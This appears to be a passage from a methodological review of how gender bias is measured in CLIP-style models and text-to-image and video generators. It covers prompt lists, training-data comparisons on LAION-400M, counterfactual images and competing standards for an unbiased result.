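Some prompts included details beyond the concept being tested. The one for "reading" was "an image of a person reading a romantic novel and drinking tea", so its score of -0.088 for DALL-E 2 is poor evidence about reading. Mandal and colleagues suggest that Stable Diffusion may be more biased than DALL-E 2, but their table of averages has a misplaced decimal point, giving -0.98 for Stable Diffusion's female-leaning occupations when the individual scores average -0.098. With that corrected, Stable Diffusion's average for all female-leaning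 concepts is about -0.08, close to DALL-E 2's -0.07.

A larger problem is that the score is calculated with CLIP, so CLIP's own associations affect it. Two of the four components do not use the pictures of the concept. Suppose a generator drew ten women and ten men as nurses, and both components based on those pictures were zero. If the prompt scored -0.04 against the pictures of men and women and -0.05 against the gendered words, the composite would still be -0.09. The text-text component is also the same for both generators, because it compares the same prompts with the same words. Some of the agreement between DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion therefore comes from how the score is calculated.

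The text components are still worth reporting separately. *FAIRT2V* (2026) identifies the CLIP text encoder as the main source of gender bias in video generators, although it checked this on videos of only four occupations.

Even a score based only on generated images can differ greatly from a count of the men and women they show. For *VEAT Quantifies Implicit Associations in Text-to-Video Generator Sora*, Sun, Saxon and colleagues (2026) generated 30 short videos for each of 17 occupations with OpenAI's Sora and used CLIP to compare them with videos of men and women. The effect sizes had a correlation of 0.93 with the share of men in each occupation's workforce. But for doctors, engineers and software developers, human raters saw men in more than 27 of the 30 videos, while the effect sizes were below 0.5, which researchers usually call small to medium. Sun and colleagues attribute the mismatch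 to features such as work clothes, which also affect CLIP's similarity scores.

### 3,217 prompts about daily life

Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, counted people instead, and used a far broader list. It has four parts:

- 1,405 activities that American crowd workers had reported doing recently
- 737 places from a standard collection of scenes
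- 500 common physical objects from WordNet, a dictionary-like database of English words
- 575 occupations from US labour statistics

A language model put each entry into a template, such as "a person and a (object)" or "a person working as (occupation)". Each prompt had five versions, which began with "a person", "an individual", "someone", "a friend" or "a colleague". The researchers generated 40 pictures per version, or 200 per prompt, with each of five models: Flux, Flux-Schnell and three versions of Stable Diffusion 3 and 3.5. The total was 3,217,000 pictures.

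One program then found each person and cropped the picture around them, and InternVL2-8B, a model that answers in words, classified each crop as female, male or unclear. Cropping makes the background, such as a kitchen, less likely to affect the label, but a crop still includes clothes and anything the person is holding. The researchers tested the classifier on 229 single-person photographs from VisoGender, and it matched the human labels on 228, though the generated pictures may be harder to classify.

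The researchers removed pictures with no person, with no recognisable gender, or with both a man and a woman. They also dropped a prompt for a model if fewer than 100 of that model's pictures for it were usable. They calculated the share of women for each prompt from the remaining 2,293,295 pictures.

The filtering kept about 94% of the occupation pictures but only 62% of the activity pictures. Removing mixed pictures can also change the result. Suppose that, of 200 pictures of an activity, 90 show a woman alone, 30 show a man alone and 80 show a couple. The share of women is 75% without the couples, but 61% if each couple counts once for each gender.

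Finally, the researchers grouped prompts with similar meanings by clustering their embeddings, then had a language model name each group. The results below are averages over the prompts in each group and over the five models.

| Area | Share of women |
|---|---|
| Household | laundry 68%, dishes 66%, making the bed 65%, vacuuming 56%, watering the lawn 46%, mowing the lawn 15%, outside work 5% |
| Care and shopping | baby care 88%, shopping 83%, baking 76% |
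| Work and money | teaching 63%, job interviews 41%, regular work 34%, money-making 24% |
| Sport | yoga and similar activities 83%, baseball places 7%, football 2% |
| Technical activities and objects | audio equipment 28%, vehicles 26%, metal objects 21%, computer gaming 9%, car maintenance 8% |
| Other objects | jewellery 77%, fruit 63%, musical instruments 27% |

Image generators tend to show women doing indoor housework and, more strongly, men doing outdoor housework. The figures depend on how the activities are grouped. When Girrbach and colleagues clustered all the activities together, the mowing group had 3% women, but when they clustered only the household chores, it had 15%. The rubbish and cleaning group looks nearly balanced at 42% women, but it combines rubbish prompts that mostly produced men with housework prompts that mostly produced women.

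A few prompts were not neutral. For example, prompts about parents and sons produced 98% men, probably because many of the pictures showed the son.

Occupations were the most polarised part of the list. Women made up 96% of the people in pictures of nursing jobs and 1% in pictures of construction jobs. The researchers could compare the pictures with the American workforce for 365 occupations. Depending on the model, the pictures exaggerated the majority in 79% to 88% of mostly male occupations, but in only 41% to 63% of mostly female ones. The generators therefore exaggerated many existing majorities, but they also shifted many occupations towards men.

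### Preselected and broad lists

Mandal and colleagues could only test the stereotypes already on their list. With their broad list, Girrbach and colleagues unexpectedly found that images for musical instruments as a group showed only 27% women. Earlier research links some instruments with women and others with men, and the generators partly followed this pattern, with more women for flutes and violins than for drums and guitars.

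A broad list of concepts can also show whether images lean toward one gender overall. Mandal and colleagues chose 14 concepts for each gender, so the average of their scores depends heavily on which concepts they picked. Girrbach and colleagues did not choose concepts by gender, and found that prompts for most places produced mainly images of men and that the share of women for objects clustered around 40%. Compared with that 40%, fruit (63% women) and metal objects (21%) are about equally far off, but compared with an even split, only metal objects look strongly gendered.

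Girrbach and colleagues' broad list has no stereotype labels, so they had to interpret each difference afterwards. They support many of their interpretations with research on who does which chores or plays which sports, but they have no such evidence for fruit. Picking the most extreme of 165 activity groups also favours small groups, because averages over fewer prompts vary more.

For *IMPLICIT-Bench*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) turned stereotypes from two text-only tests, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, into 4,705 sets of three prompts. Each set has a neutral prompt, one that names the stereotypical attribute, and one that names the opposite attribute. They generated pictures with the open model Qwen-Image and kept the 1,831 sets whose neutral pictures resembled the stereotypical ones more than the opposite ones, according to at least one of two judging models. The neutral prompts in these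 sets produced the stereotype in 52% of pictures and its opposite in 5%. The paper also gives figures for the same prompts before selection.

Those rates apply only to prompts that the researchers had selected for leaning towards the stereotype. When they generated new pictures for samples of 300 kept and 300 rejected sets, 61% of the kept sets leaned towards the stereotype, compared with 9% of the rejected ones. Weighted by group size, that is about 29% of the original list. The selected list is useful for studying strong stereotypes, but it greatly overstates how often a recorded stereotype appears in pictures. Only 370 of its 1,831 sets concern gender, so the overall rates also aren't specific to gender.

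Another option is to search for prompts that produce a skew. In *Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search*, activity prompts from a language model produced 35% men and 35% women. Searching for prompts that favour men changed this to 73% men and 7% women. Searching for prompts that favour women had a much weaker effect for activities, with 52% women and 48% men, but for objects it reached 70% women and 20% men. Such a search shows that some ordinary-looking prompts produce a strong skew, but it cannot estimate how common they are.

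### Newer generators and the default person

The tilt towards men is not universal. In *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, Balestrio (2026) tested two commercial generators with prompts that mention no activity, object or occupation. Each generator made 400 pictures per prompt. The table shows the share of men.

| Prompt | GPT Image 1.5 | Gemini Flash 2.5 Image |
|---|---|---|
| "a human being" | 99.2% | 13.5% |
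| "an individual" | 92.0% | 10.2% |
| "a person" | 63.7% | 1.0% |
| "someone" | 27.5% | 0.5% |

If Gemini Flash 2.5 Image drew equal numbers of women and men for "a person mowing the lawn", that would be strong evidence of a link between mowing and men, even though the result would look balanced. With GPT Image 1.5, changing "a person" to "someone" could alter the result more than changing the activity. Girrbach and colleagues found that wording had only small effects in their five open models, and they averaged over five wordings. A test of a commercial generator should include the bare prompt, with no activity, in every wording it uses.

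Newer models are not consistently more balanced. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (Gupta and Brown, 2026) used four generations of Stable Diffusion to generate 8,000 pictures of 20 occupations, half of them historically women's work. The share of men was 77.0% for version 1.5, 77.3% for 2.1, 81.0% for SDXL and 70.1% for 3 Medium. Across all four models, 57.6% of the people in the historically female occupations were men. *Beyond the Prompt* (2025), a study of hospital professions in six open models, found that Qwen-Image and SDXL skewed strongly towards men, while FLUX.1-dev generated women in most roles. Despite these differences, all six models depicted every nurse as a woman.

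When a prompt names both an occupation and an activity, the occupation can influence the depicted person's gender more than the activity does. In *ContextBias*, Kolli, Emami and colleagues (2026) placed 92 occupations in related and unrelated settings and generated 66,240 pictures with four open models. Dancers were women in 98% to 100% of the pictures, depending on the model, and mechanics were men in 94% to 100%, with little change between settings. Kolli and colleagues selected these examples because they were stable, so they don't represent all 92 occupations. They still show why prompts for activity tests should use "a person doing yoga" rather than "a mechanic doing yoga".

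Naming a gender in the prompt does not always override a generator's default. Qwen-Image drew a man for "a mover helping with relocation", and still drew a man in every sampled picture when Dai and colleagues asked for a woman mover. Across all kinds of stereotype, when all three pictures from a neutral prompt had shown the stereotype, requests for the stereotypical attribute succeeded 97% of the time and requests for the opposite succeeded 54% of the time. The newer commercial generators GPT Image 2 and Nano Banana 2 also had strong defaults on the neutral prompts, even though the researchers had selected those prompts using Qwen-Image alone. On a scale from 0 to 5, their pictures had average stereotype scores of 3.49 and 3.16, compared with 3.39 for Qwen-Image.

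A general instruction to avoid bias can also increase it for some occupations. When Sun and colleagues added one to their Sora prompts, the videos shifted towards women for every occupation. This brought occupations associated with men closer to balance but strengthened the association with women for nurses and elementary school teachers.

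## How far the training data explains the associations

If most pictures of nurses on the web show women, a model trained on them could learn to link nurses with women from that imbalance alone. Checking this requires access to the training data, which OpenAI never released for its original CLIP. Researchers therefore use LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million captioned web pictures, and open models trained on it or on similar collections.

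Hamidieh and colleagues made a small check of this kind. For each of seven occupations that CLIP had stereotyped by gender, they collected the LAION-400M captions that contained the occupation and at least one gendered pronoun, then calculated each gender's share.

| Occupation | Female | Male | Captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| maid | 72.1% | 27.9% | 6,917 |
| nurse | 69.0% | 31.0% | 18,742 |
| housekeeper | 65.7% | 34.3% | 787 |
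| assistant | 43.6% | 56.4% | 12,423 |
| farmer | 32.6% | 67.4% | 11,493 |
| porter | 32.1% | 67.9% | 2,784 |
| CEO | 25.8% | 74.2% | 11,939 |

The gender shares in the data for "maid", "farmer" and "CEO" skew in the same direction as the model's associations. But seven words chosen for their strong associations cannot show whether the data and the model's associations match in general. The OpenCLIP model in the study was also trained on a larger LAION collection, with two billion image-text pairs.

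Captions alone are weak evidence. A caption such as "Nurse at work" has no pronoun, so it isn't counted. In "A nurse comforts a patient and her son", the pronoun refers to someone other than the nurse. CLIP learns by matching words with pictures, so the people in the pictures matter more than the pronouns. Hamidieh and colleagues looked at only a hand-picked sample of the pictures, and they call the analysis a proof of concept.

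### Labelling 200 million pictured people

Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, labelled the pictures themselves. They had copies of about 376 million of the pairs, because some pictures had disappeared from the web. Their procedure had four steps:

1. A detection program drew a box around each person. The researchers discarded boxes with a side shorter than 30 pixels, since automatic gender labels no longer matched human ones reliably below that size. This left 199.9 million boxes in 107.5 million pictures.
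2. Three models that answer in words labelled a sample of three million boxes as female, male, mixed or unclear. The researchers selected 100,000 of these, nearly all with a label on which three models agreed.
3. They used most of the selected boxes to train a classifier, which then labelled every box in the collection.
4. They labelled a whole picture female if it showed only women, male if it showed only men, and mixed if it showed both. People of unclear gender did not affect the label.

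About 42% of the boxes showed men and 35% showed women.

The classifier matched the agreed labels on 97.2% of the boxes held back for testing. This overstates its accuracy, because the three models had disagreed on about 27% of the three million boxes, and few of those harder cases were in the test. On two other collections with human labels, the classifier's accuracy was 95% and 90%. The researchers attribute the lower figure to mistakes in that collection's labels.

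Two people also labelled 648 of the LAION pictures. Where they had labelled someone male, the classifier never chose female, or the reverse. The disagreements were over pictures that the annotators considered unclear or mixed. Sometimes the classifier had inferred a gender from the clothes of a person who was mostly hidden.

Such inferences could distort the comparison with CLIP. If the classifier labels a hidden figure in scrubs as a woman because of the stereotype the researchers are trying to trace, it raises the measured share of women among nurses and makes the data and the model appear more similar than they are. The human check suggests that this problem is small, but its 648 pictures include few examples of any one occupation.

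### Comparing the data with the models

For each concept, Girrbach and colleagues calculated one number from the data and one from the model. For the first, they found all captions containing the concept, kept those whose pictures showed only women or only men, and took the share showing women. If 1,000 pictures remain for "nurse" and 800 show women, the share is 0.80. The second number is d(*c*), the standardised difference used in the word-list tests, for a CLIP model trained on LAION-400M. They then plotted each concept as a point on a graph and fitted a straight line through the points.

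Girrbach and colleagues took their main list from Guilbeault and colleagues, who had used 3,488 social categories, such as "sailor", "client" and "homeowner", to study gender bias in online image searches. The second list was So-B-IT. From both lists, Girrbach and colleagues kept only words that have an entry in the WordNet dictionary and appear at least 100 times in LAION-400M, which left 2,261 social categories and 356 So-B-IT words.

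The researchers dropped rare words because a share based on few pictures is unreliable. With a true share of 50%, the standard error is about 16 percentage points for ten pictures and 5 points for 100. Some of the remaining words may still have noisy shares, since many captions belong to pictures with no people or with both genders. If a word with 100 captions has only 25 usable pictures, the standard error is 10 points.

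The researchers measured Stable Diffusion's associations by the share of women in the pictures it generated for "A picture of a (category)". They aimed for 100 pictures per category that showed exactly one person of recognisable gender, and stopped after 500 attempts.

The table gives the results for the Guilbeault list. R² is the proportion of the variance in the model's scores that the line accounts for.

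| Model | Pictures used to measure the model's association | Correlation | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | CausalFaces, a set of faces | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| CLIP | Phase, web pictures of people | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| CLIP | LAION-400M | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.1 | its own output | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | its own output | 0.80 | 0.63 |

The three results for CLIP use the same model and training data, so the range in R², from 0.57 to 0.71, comes only from the choice of test pictures. One likely reason is that pictures of whole people include clothes and surroundings. If the LAION pictures of women include more hospital uniforms than those of men, "nurse" will be closer to the women's pictures partly because of the uniforms. A set of faces removes most such cues, so its R², the lowest of the three, may be the best estimate for perceived gender.

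The pattern was similar across 12 CLIP models, but the fits were weaker for So-B-IT. Girrbach and colleagues suggest that its more general words, especially adjectives, often appear in captions that do not describe a person. For example, a picture of a woman baking might have a caption about a "rich chocolate cake", which would count towards the share of women for "rich".

In a separate analysis of 59 crime words and 42 personality traits, the correlations were positive but low. The researchers attribute this to the small number of words, but a small sample makes a correlation more uncertain, not systematically lower. For the crime words, a better explanation is that nearly all of them leaned towards men in both the data and the model, which left little variation to predict.

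### What "60 to 70% of the bias predicted" means

Girrbach and colleagues report that a linear fit predicts 60 to 70% of the gender bias in CLIP and Stable Diffusion, meaning 60 to 70% of the variance across concepts. Suppose the association scores have a standard deviation of 0.50. Guessing the average score for every concept then gives a typical error of 0.50. With an R² of 0.64, guessing from the share of women reduces the typical error to 0.30, but the prediction for any single occupation can still be far off.

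R² also doesn't measure how large the bias is. If training doubled every association score, or shifted every concept towards men by an equal amount, the points would fit a line equally well and R² would stay the same. There is some evidence of such a shift. Concepts with about as many pictures of women as of men tended to lean towards men in CLIP, and Stable Diffusion generated mostly men for many concepts that appeared mainly with women in the data.

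The correlation does not show that changing the pictures would change the model by a corresponding amount. Stable Diffusion was trained on parts of LAION-5B, which is much larger than LAION-400M, yet its scores fit the LAION-400M shares about as well as CLIP's do. The shares may therefore describe the web in general as much as one model's training data. Comparing them with the scores of a CLIP model trained on a quite different collection would be a useful control. Gendered words such as "actress" would also improve the fit between shares and scores.

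Several things could make up the remaining 30 to 40%:

- **Measurement error.** Noisy shares and wrong gender labels lower R² even if the data fully determine the associations. Words with several meanings have the same effect, such as "porter", which is also a beer and a surname.
- **Indirect links.** "Nurse" may often appear in captions with "caring". If "caring" appears mostly with women, it could strengthen the link between nurses and women beyond what the pictures of nurses would produce.
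- **A curved relationship.** In CLIP, the concepts most strongly tied to men in the data had even stronger associations than a straight line predicts. But fitting a curve raised R² by only one to three percentage points.
- **The training process.** The order and selection of examples, or the training method, may strengthen some associations. Testing this would require training CLIP again from scratch.

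### Data source and data size

Comparisons of public models also suggest that training data influences bias, though less clearly than their summaries imply. In a regression, Ghate and colleagues found that training data was the best predictor of bias, and that the number of training pairs and the number of parameters had no significant effect. Models trained on CC12M, a collection of 12 million image-text pairs, were among the least biased. Compared with CC12M, effect sizes were about 0.3 to 0.4 higher for most other datasets and 0.61 higher for DFN, which a neural network had filtered for quality.

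CC12M's creators had replaced people's names in the captions with "person", and Ghate and colleagues suggest that this may have reduced bias. Gender balance is an unlikely explanation, since Girrbach and colleagues found that the overall balance in CC12M was similar to that in LAION-400M. However, the regression pools tests of gender, race and age with tests of whether a model associates flowers with pleasantness more than insects. A filtered dataset could raise the pooled score by strengthening the association between flowers and pleasantness. None of the tests concerns occupations, so the regression is only indirect evidence about the link between nurses and women.

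Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2025), in *Data Matters Most*, compared OpenAI's CLIP with OpenCLIP models of the same two sizes, using words for crime and character traits. They state in the abstract that training on LAION instead of OpenAI's data improves gender fairness, but their results depend on model size. On FairFace, the gender skew for crime words was lower in OpenCLIP than in CLIP for the smaller model (0.45 against 1.19) but higher for the larger one (2.18 against 0.23). A skew of 2.18 means that one gender received crime labels about 3.2 times as often as the other. Such ratios are unstable when the label is rare, and the larger OpenCLIP model gave crime labels to only 3% of the faces. The study supports the claim that the data source matters, but it does not establish which source is fairer.

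In *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025) trained their own models to isolate the effect of dataset size. They collected 100 billion image-text pairs from the web and drew random samples of one billion and ten billion. Random sampling keeps the mix of content nearly the same, so the share of women appearing with each occupation should be about the same in all three collections. They trained SigLIP models of three sizes on each collection, using 100 billion examples per model and repeating pairs where necessary.

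More data did not reduce either kind of bias. All nine models preferred the label "male" to "female" for 83% to 88% of random pictures, with no consistent trend. To test occupations, Wang and colleagues had the largest model choose one label from pairs such as "nurse" and "doctor" or "secretary" and "manager" for FairFace portraits. The gender differences were no smaller with 100 billion training pairs than with ten billion. This is good evidence that collecting more of the same web data will not remove the associations, but it does not show what changing the mix of data would do.

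### Retraining on balanced data

The most direct test is to change the mix of training data and retrain the model, as Alabdulmohsin and colleagues did in 2024. To balance the data by gender and occupation, their algorithm gives each image-text pair a weight and uses the weights to select about 90% of the pairs.

Besides the CLIP experiments described earlier, they trained two SigLIP models on high-quality web data, one with balancing and one without. To test "nurse", for example, they showed a model one picture of a man and one of a woman and had it choose which one was the nurse. The score for each occupation is the difference between how often the model chose the man and how often it chose the woman. The table gives the largest difference for any occupation, in percentage points.

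| Test pictures | Original data | Balanced data | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairFace | 38.8 | 29.9 | 23% |
| UTKFace | 38.2 | 33.7 | 12% |
| MIAP | 28.4 | 20.5 | 28% |

On FairFace, a difference of 38.8 points means the model chose one gender about 69% of the time. After balancing, it still did so about 65% of the time. In the CLIP experiments, balancing had no significant effect on how well the models distinguished women from men, so the lower bias there did not come from an inability to tell them apart.

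These experiments show that the data cause part of the bias, but it is harder to say why so much remained. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues point out that even if pilots appear equally often as women and men, cockpits look like machines, and other pictures of machines may show mostly men. The balancing for these SigLIP models also covered a list of such related concepts, but no list can include them all. Automatic labels also miss some people and occupations, so part of the original imbalance remains.

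The reductions of 12% to 28% are compatible with the 60 to 70% of Girrbach and colleagues, because the reductions concern only the most biased occupation, which may differ between the two models, while R² describes the pattern across more than 2,000 concepts. But they are a reason not to read R² as the share of bias that balanced data would remove. For a closer test, researchers could use the LAION-400M labels to change the share of women for half of the concepts, retrain CLIP, and measure whether the scores for those concepts moved more than the scores for the rest.

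## Whether the scores measure gender, and which baseline they need

Most of these tests measure gender bias as the difference between a model's scores for pictures of women and pictures of men. But in many photo collections, men appear more often on sports fields and women more often in kitchens, so the model may be responding to objects such as a bat or a stove rather than to gender.

Smith, Farinha and colleagues (2023), in *Balancing the Picture*, demonstrated the problem with a ranking program that has no information about gender. They replaced every gendered word in COCO's captions with a neutral one, and the program then ranked the captions by the words they shared with a query. The researchers counted the women and men in the matching pictures and computed a score for each query:

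MaxSkew@K = ln (share of the overrepresented gender in the top K / that gender's share in the collection)

If men make up 60% of the top 100 pictures and 50% of the collection, the score is ln 1.2, or about 0.18. On a collection with equal numbers of women and men, the average score for the top 25 pictures was 0.25 for the word-matching program, 0.24 for CLIP and 0.14 for a random ranking. A query about skateboarding returns mostly pictures of men because most of the skateboarders in COCO are men. CLIP's score on these photographs is therefore poor evidence that it has learned anything about gender.

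### Masked objects and blurred backgrounds

Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues (2025, *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks*) tested how much a person's surroundings affect bias scores on four widely used photo collections. They first trained classifiers to guess the person's gender from either a list of the objects in the photo or the photo with the person blacked out. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

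| Collection | Source of the photographs | Women | Men | Accuracy from objects | Accuracy from background |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO-gender | COCO | 1,568 | 3,156 | 76.3% | 60.9% |
| FACET | Segment Anything | 7,009 | 21,776 | 70.6% | 62.1% |
| MIAP | Open Images | 1,459 | 4,501 | 73.3% | 58.3% |
| PHASE | Conceptual Captions | 4,031 | 6,831 | 81.3% | 66.3% |

The objects include clothing. In the paper's example of a tennis player, the list contains a skirt as well as a racket, so part of the accuracy comes from what people wear.

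The researchers then blacked out 10%, 20% or 30% of the objects, or applied one of three strengths of blur to everything except the person. People who looked at a sample of the most heavily altered pictures still recognised the labelled gender at least 99.5% of the time. Changing the colour affected the bias scores less than blacking out objects or blurring did, and changing the brightness affected them least.

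For six models that answer in words, the researchers reused the questions from the test of 22 assistants and again subtracted the "yes" rate for women from the rate for men. For five contrastive models, three of them versions of CLIP, they used MaxSkew for the top 1,000 pictures. They measured sensitivity as the relative change in the score:

Δ = 100 × |score before − score after| / |score before|

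In the abstract of *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks*, Hirota and colleagues report that masking 10% of objects or weakly blurring backgrounds shifted scores by up to 175% in generative models and 43% in CLIP variants. Both maximums come from blurring. The raw scores, listed in an appendix, give context for these percentages.

| Change | Model and collection | Score before | Score after | Published Δ |
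|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak blur | mPLUG-Owl3, COCO-gender | −0.92 points | −2.53 points | 175% |
| 10% of objects masked | InternVL-2.5, MIAP | 0.83 points | 0.42 points | 49% |
| Weak blur | CLIP ViT-B/32, PHASE | 0.180 | 0.250 | 43% |
| 10% of objects masked | CLIP ViT-B/32, FACET | 0.160 | 0.127 | 22% |

The 175% change is an increase of 1.6 percentage points. The scores start near zero partly because links to men and links to women cancel out when averaged over all questions. The experiment shows that a model's overall tendency to say "yes" to one gender depends on the background, but it doesn't show how much the background affects a specific link, such as the one between nurses and women. For CLIP on PHASE, the change is roughly equivalent to the majority gender's share of the top 1,000 pictures rising from 60% to 64%.

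Masking 10% of the objects lowered the score of every contrastive model on every collection, which suggests that objects had produced part of the measured skew. The weak blur raised every one of these scores, although it should have lowered them if backgrounds had merely made the models look biased. With less background detail, the person may have had more influence on the similarity, or the blur may have made ordinary photographs look like portraits. The experiment is strong evidence that the surroundings affect these scores, but weaker evidence for the paper's conclusion that the scores reflect the surroundings rather than gender.

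Comparisons between models are also fragile. On FACET, Qwen2-VL had the smallest bias of the five models compared, but the second largest after the researchers masked objects.

Hirota and colleagues recommend reporting Δ beside the bias score. They would trust a model with a score of 0.05 and an average Δ of 10% more than one with a score of 0.03 and a Δ of 50%. They also suggest a combined score, bias × (1 + αΔ), where α sets the weight given to stability. With α = 1, the two models score 0.055 and 0.045, so the less stable model still looks better, and the order reverses only if α exceeds 2. Sensitivity is worth reporting, but a change in points is easier to interpret than a percentage. A model whose score moves from 0.1 to 0.3 points has a Δ of 200%, although it shows almost no bias either time.

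### Generated and edited people

Another response is to make pictures in which only the person changes. Smith and colleagues used an AI editor to produce a male and a female version of each of 3,973 COCO photographs, leaving everything outside a box around the person untouched. CLIP's MaxSkew for the top 25 pictures was 0.26 on balanced real photographs and 0.23 on the edited ones. Scores for the five models tested ranged from 0.22 to 0.28 on the real photographs but only from 0.22 to 0.24 on the edited ones, so much of the apparent difference between models came from the photographs. Smith and colleagues warn, however, that the editor could add pink clothes to make someone look feminine or a beard to make someone look masculine.

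Howard, Madasu and colleagues (2024), in *SocialCounterfactuals*, generated the whole scene. For each of 260 occupations, they used Stable Diffusion to make sets of pictures that share a layout but vary the worker's race and gender. Other sets vary physical characteristics. The collection has 170,832 pictures and includes many combinations that are rare in real photographs. However, the team used CLIP to discard pictures whose intended race or gender it could not detect, so the collection may leave out people whose gender is hard for CLIP to recognise. Any tendencies of the image generator also remain, such as drawing women and men with different clothes or expressions.

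The scores also need a chance baseline. In the race and gender test, Howard and colleagues had each model retrieve 12 pictures for an occupation and compared the mix with an equal share for each of 12 groups. On occupations set aside for testing, the average MaxSkew was 1.02 for CLIP, 0.98 for the similar model FLAVA and 1.40 for a third model, ALIP. The researchers conclude that all six models they tested were significantly skewed. But a random ranking would also average about 1.0, because at least one group almost always appears two or three times among 12 pictures. Of these three scores, only ALIP's is clearly higher than that. CLIP and FLAVA could still be biased, because an unbiased model can score well below 1.0. A model that ranked pictures only by layout, for example, would return all 12 versions of one scene, one for each group, and score 0.

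### Changing only the face

Chen and colleagues edited only the faces in real photographs, using eight each of CEOs, doctors, cooks, nurses, teachers and lawyers. A Google image editor made ten versions of each photograph, one for every combination of two genders and five racial groups, making 480 pictures in total. The average pixel change was more than six times as large inside the face as outside it.

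They gave the pictures to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Qwen3-VL-Plus, Llama 3.2 90B and DeepSeek-VL2 in three tasks:

- **Choosing between two versions of a photograph.** The models tended to choose men as the higher earners and women as more comfortable to approach for directions. The results for education were mixed. In a repeated run of the income question, the gender win rate was 98.6%, where 50% would mean no preference.
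- **Multiple choice about one picture.** The models placed men in higher salary bands on average. GPT-5 and Llama gave women higher levels of education, while Qwen gave men higher levels. (DeepSeek repeated the same option too often for its averages to be informative.)
- **Recommending a salary.** Each model saw a face, an occupation and a short biography, and every biography appeared with every face for that occupation. None of the three models with published significance tests had a clear overall gender gap.

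The same faces therefore produced a near-total preference in one task and no clear difference in another. Chen and colleagues conclude that the form of the task strongly affects measured bias, and the published prompts suggest why. In the two-picture task, the researchers asked the model to approximate how people in society might judge others by appearance, even if the judgments reflected stereotypes. A model that knows a stereotype but never acts on it could score close to 100%. The salary prompt instead put the model in the role of a hiring manager and gave it evidence about the candidate. Xiang and colleagues similarly found that results depended on the task when they varied the gender of the examples in a prompt.

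The multiple-choice results are less certain than the paper's text suggests. When Chen and colleagues resampled the source photographs, the confidence interval for the gender gap excluded zero in only one of eight combinations of model and question. A second measure, the divergence between the answer distributions, stayed above zero in all eight. That does not by itself show a gender difference, because divergence cannot be negative and chance differences alone make it positive.

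Face editing leaves several things uncontrolled. The editor could change hair and accessories where the new face required it, and 12.1% of the pictures had a different expression from most versions of the same photograph. The body and clothes remain those of the original person. The salary gap was 0.148 when the edited gender differed from the original and 0.112 when it matched, so the mismatch may add to the gap but does not explain all of it. In a check with a second editor on 12 photographs, the direction of Gemini's gender gap agreed between the two editors for only half of the occupations, which is no better than chance.

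The method isolates the effect of a face well, but a face is only part of how people present their gender. A photo search also processes the clothes and the room, so its users will see any skew these produce. The three tasks also measure links between gender and pay, education or safety, rather than occupation. Researchers could use the same pictures to ask whether the person is a nurse or a doctor.

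### Three standards for an unbiased result

Even with perfectly matched pictures, researchers must decide what result an unbiased model would give. Suppose they show a model 100 photographs of nurses at work, each in two versions, one with a woman's face and one with a man's. The model must label each person "nurse" or "doctor", and it labels 80 of the women and 20 of the men "nurse", so women make up 80% of the people it calls nurses.

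| Standard | Unbiased result | Verdict on this model |
|---|---|---|
| Equal association | 50% women | 30 points too many women |
| Agreement with the workforce | 87% women, as among US nurses | 7 points too few women |
| No use of gender when it is irrelevant | The same answer for both versions of every photograph | At least 60 of 100 answers change with the face |

The same result therefore counts as bias towards women, bias towards men, or a failure to look at the uniform, depending on the standard. A model can also meet one standard and fail another. A model that called 87 of the women and 13 of the men nurses would match the workforce exactly, but its answer would change with the face for at least 74 of the photographs. A model that called 50 women and 50 men nurses, but never both versions of the same photograph, would satisfy equal association, but its answer would change with the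 face for every photograph.

The case for equal association is strongest when a query has no connection with gender. Smith and colleagues apply this baseline to activities such as dancing, skateboarding and laughing, and argue that a search should be equally likely to return anyone if the query doesn't mention gender. They make an exception for contexts such as pregnancy and breastfeeding.

The equal standard also needs a balanced collection. Girrbach and colleagues describe a test by Jialu Wang and coauthors (2021) in which neutral queries on COCO photographs returned about 6.4 men in every ten pictures, which the equal standard would count as a bias towards men. But COCO's validation photographs include more than twice as many pictures of men as of women, so a random ranking of them in Smith and colleagues' test returned about seven men in ten. CLIP returned about six, which is too many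 by the equal standard but fewer than the random ranking returned.

The best argument for wanting results to match the gender ratio of the workforce is that people learn about the world from pictures. Wang and colleagues, who surveyed Americans about everyday objects, cite earlier findings that gender-biased search results can distort people's estimates of how many women and men work in an occupation. Results that match the workforce would avoid this. Comparing results with the workforce would also let researchers distinguish a model that reproduces an existing imbalance from one that exaggerates it, as Girrbach and colleagues did for image generators. But the earlier research also found that biased results can weaken people's sense of belonging, and a search that accurately shows few women engineers might do the same.

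Xiao and colleagues argue that models should ignore gender when it is irrelevant. They hold that similar individuals should receive equal treatment and that group averages can hide violations of this principle. A good average doesn't help a man in a nurse's uniform if the model calls him a doctor. The share of men among nurses doesn't justify the error either, because the picture already shows what he does.

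A model that guesses at random would appear unbiased, so Xiao and colleagues multiply accuracy by one minus the size of the bias. A model with 80% accuracy and a bias of 0.10 scores 0.72, the same as an unbiased model with 72% accuracy. The combined score still depends on a judgment about how much accuracy to give up for less bias.

The right baseline depends on the task. When the picture contains the answer, the most defensible baseline is that the model's answer stays the same whatever the pictured person's gender, provided gender is irrelevant to the question. This baseline doesn't apply to an image generator given the prompt "a nurse", because there is no pictured person whose gender a researcher could swap. For image generators and photo searches, the choice is between equal association with men and women and the actual gender split of the workforce, and researchers should report the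 distance from both.

### Activities and objects without an official figure

Labour statistics do not cover most activities and objects, so the workforce standard has no clear equivalent for them. Some countries survey how people spend their time, including on activities such as cooking, but the baseline then depends on whether one counts people or hours. Suppose 90 of 100 women and 75 of 100 men cook every week, the women for eight hours each and the men for three. Women are then 55% of the people who cook, but do 76% of the cooking. A model that shows women in 65% of its cooking pictures would overstate their share of the people who cook and understate their share of the hours.

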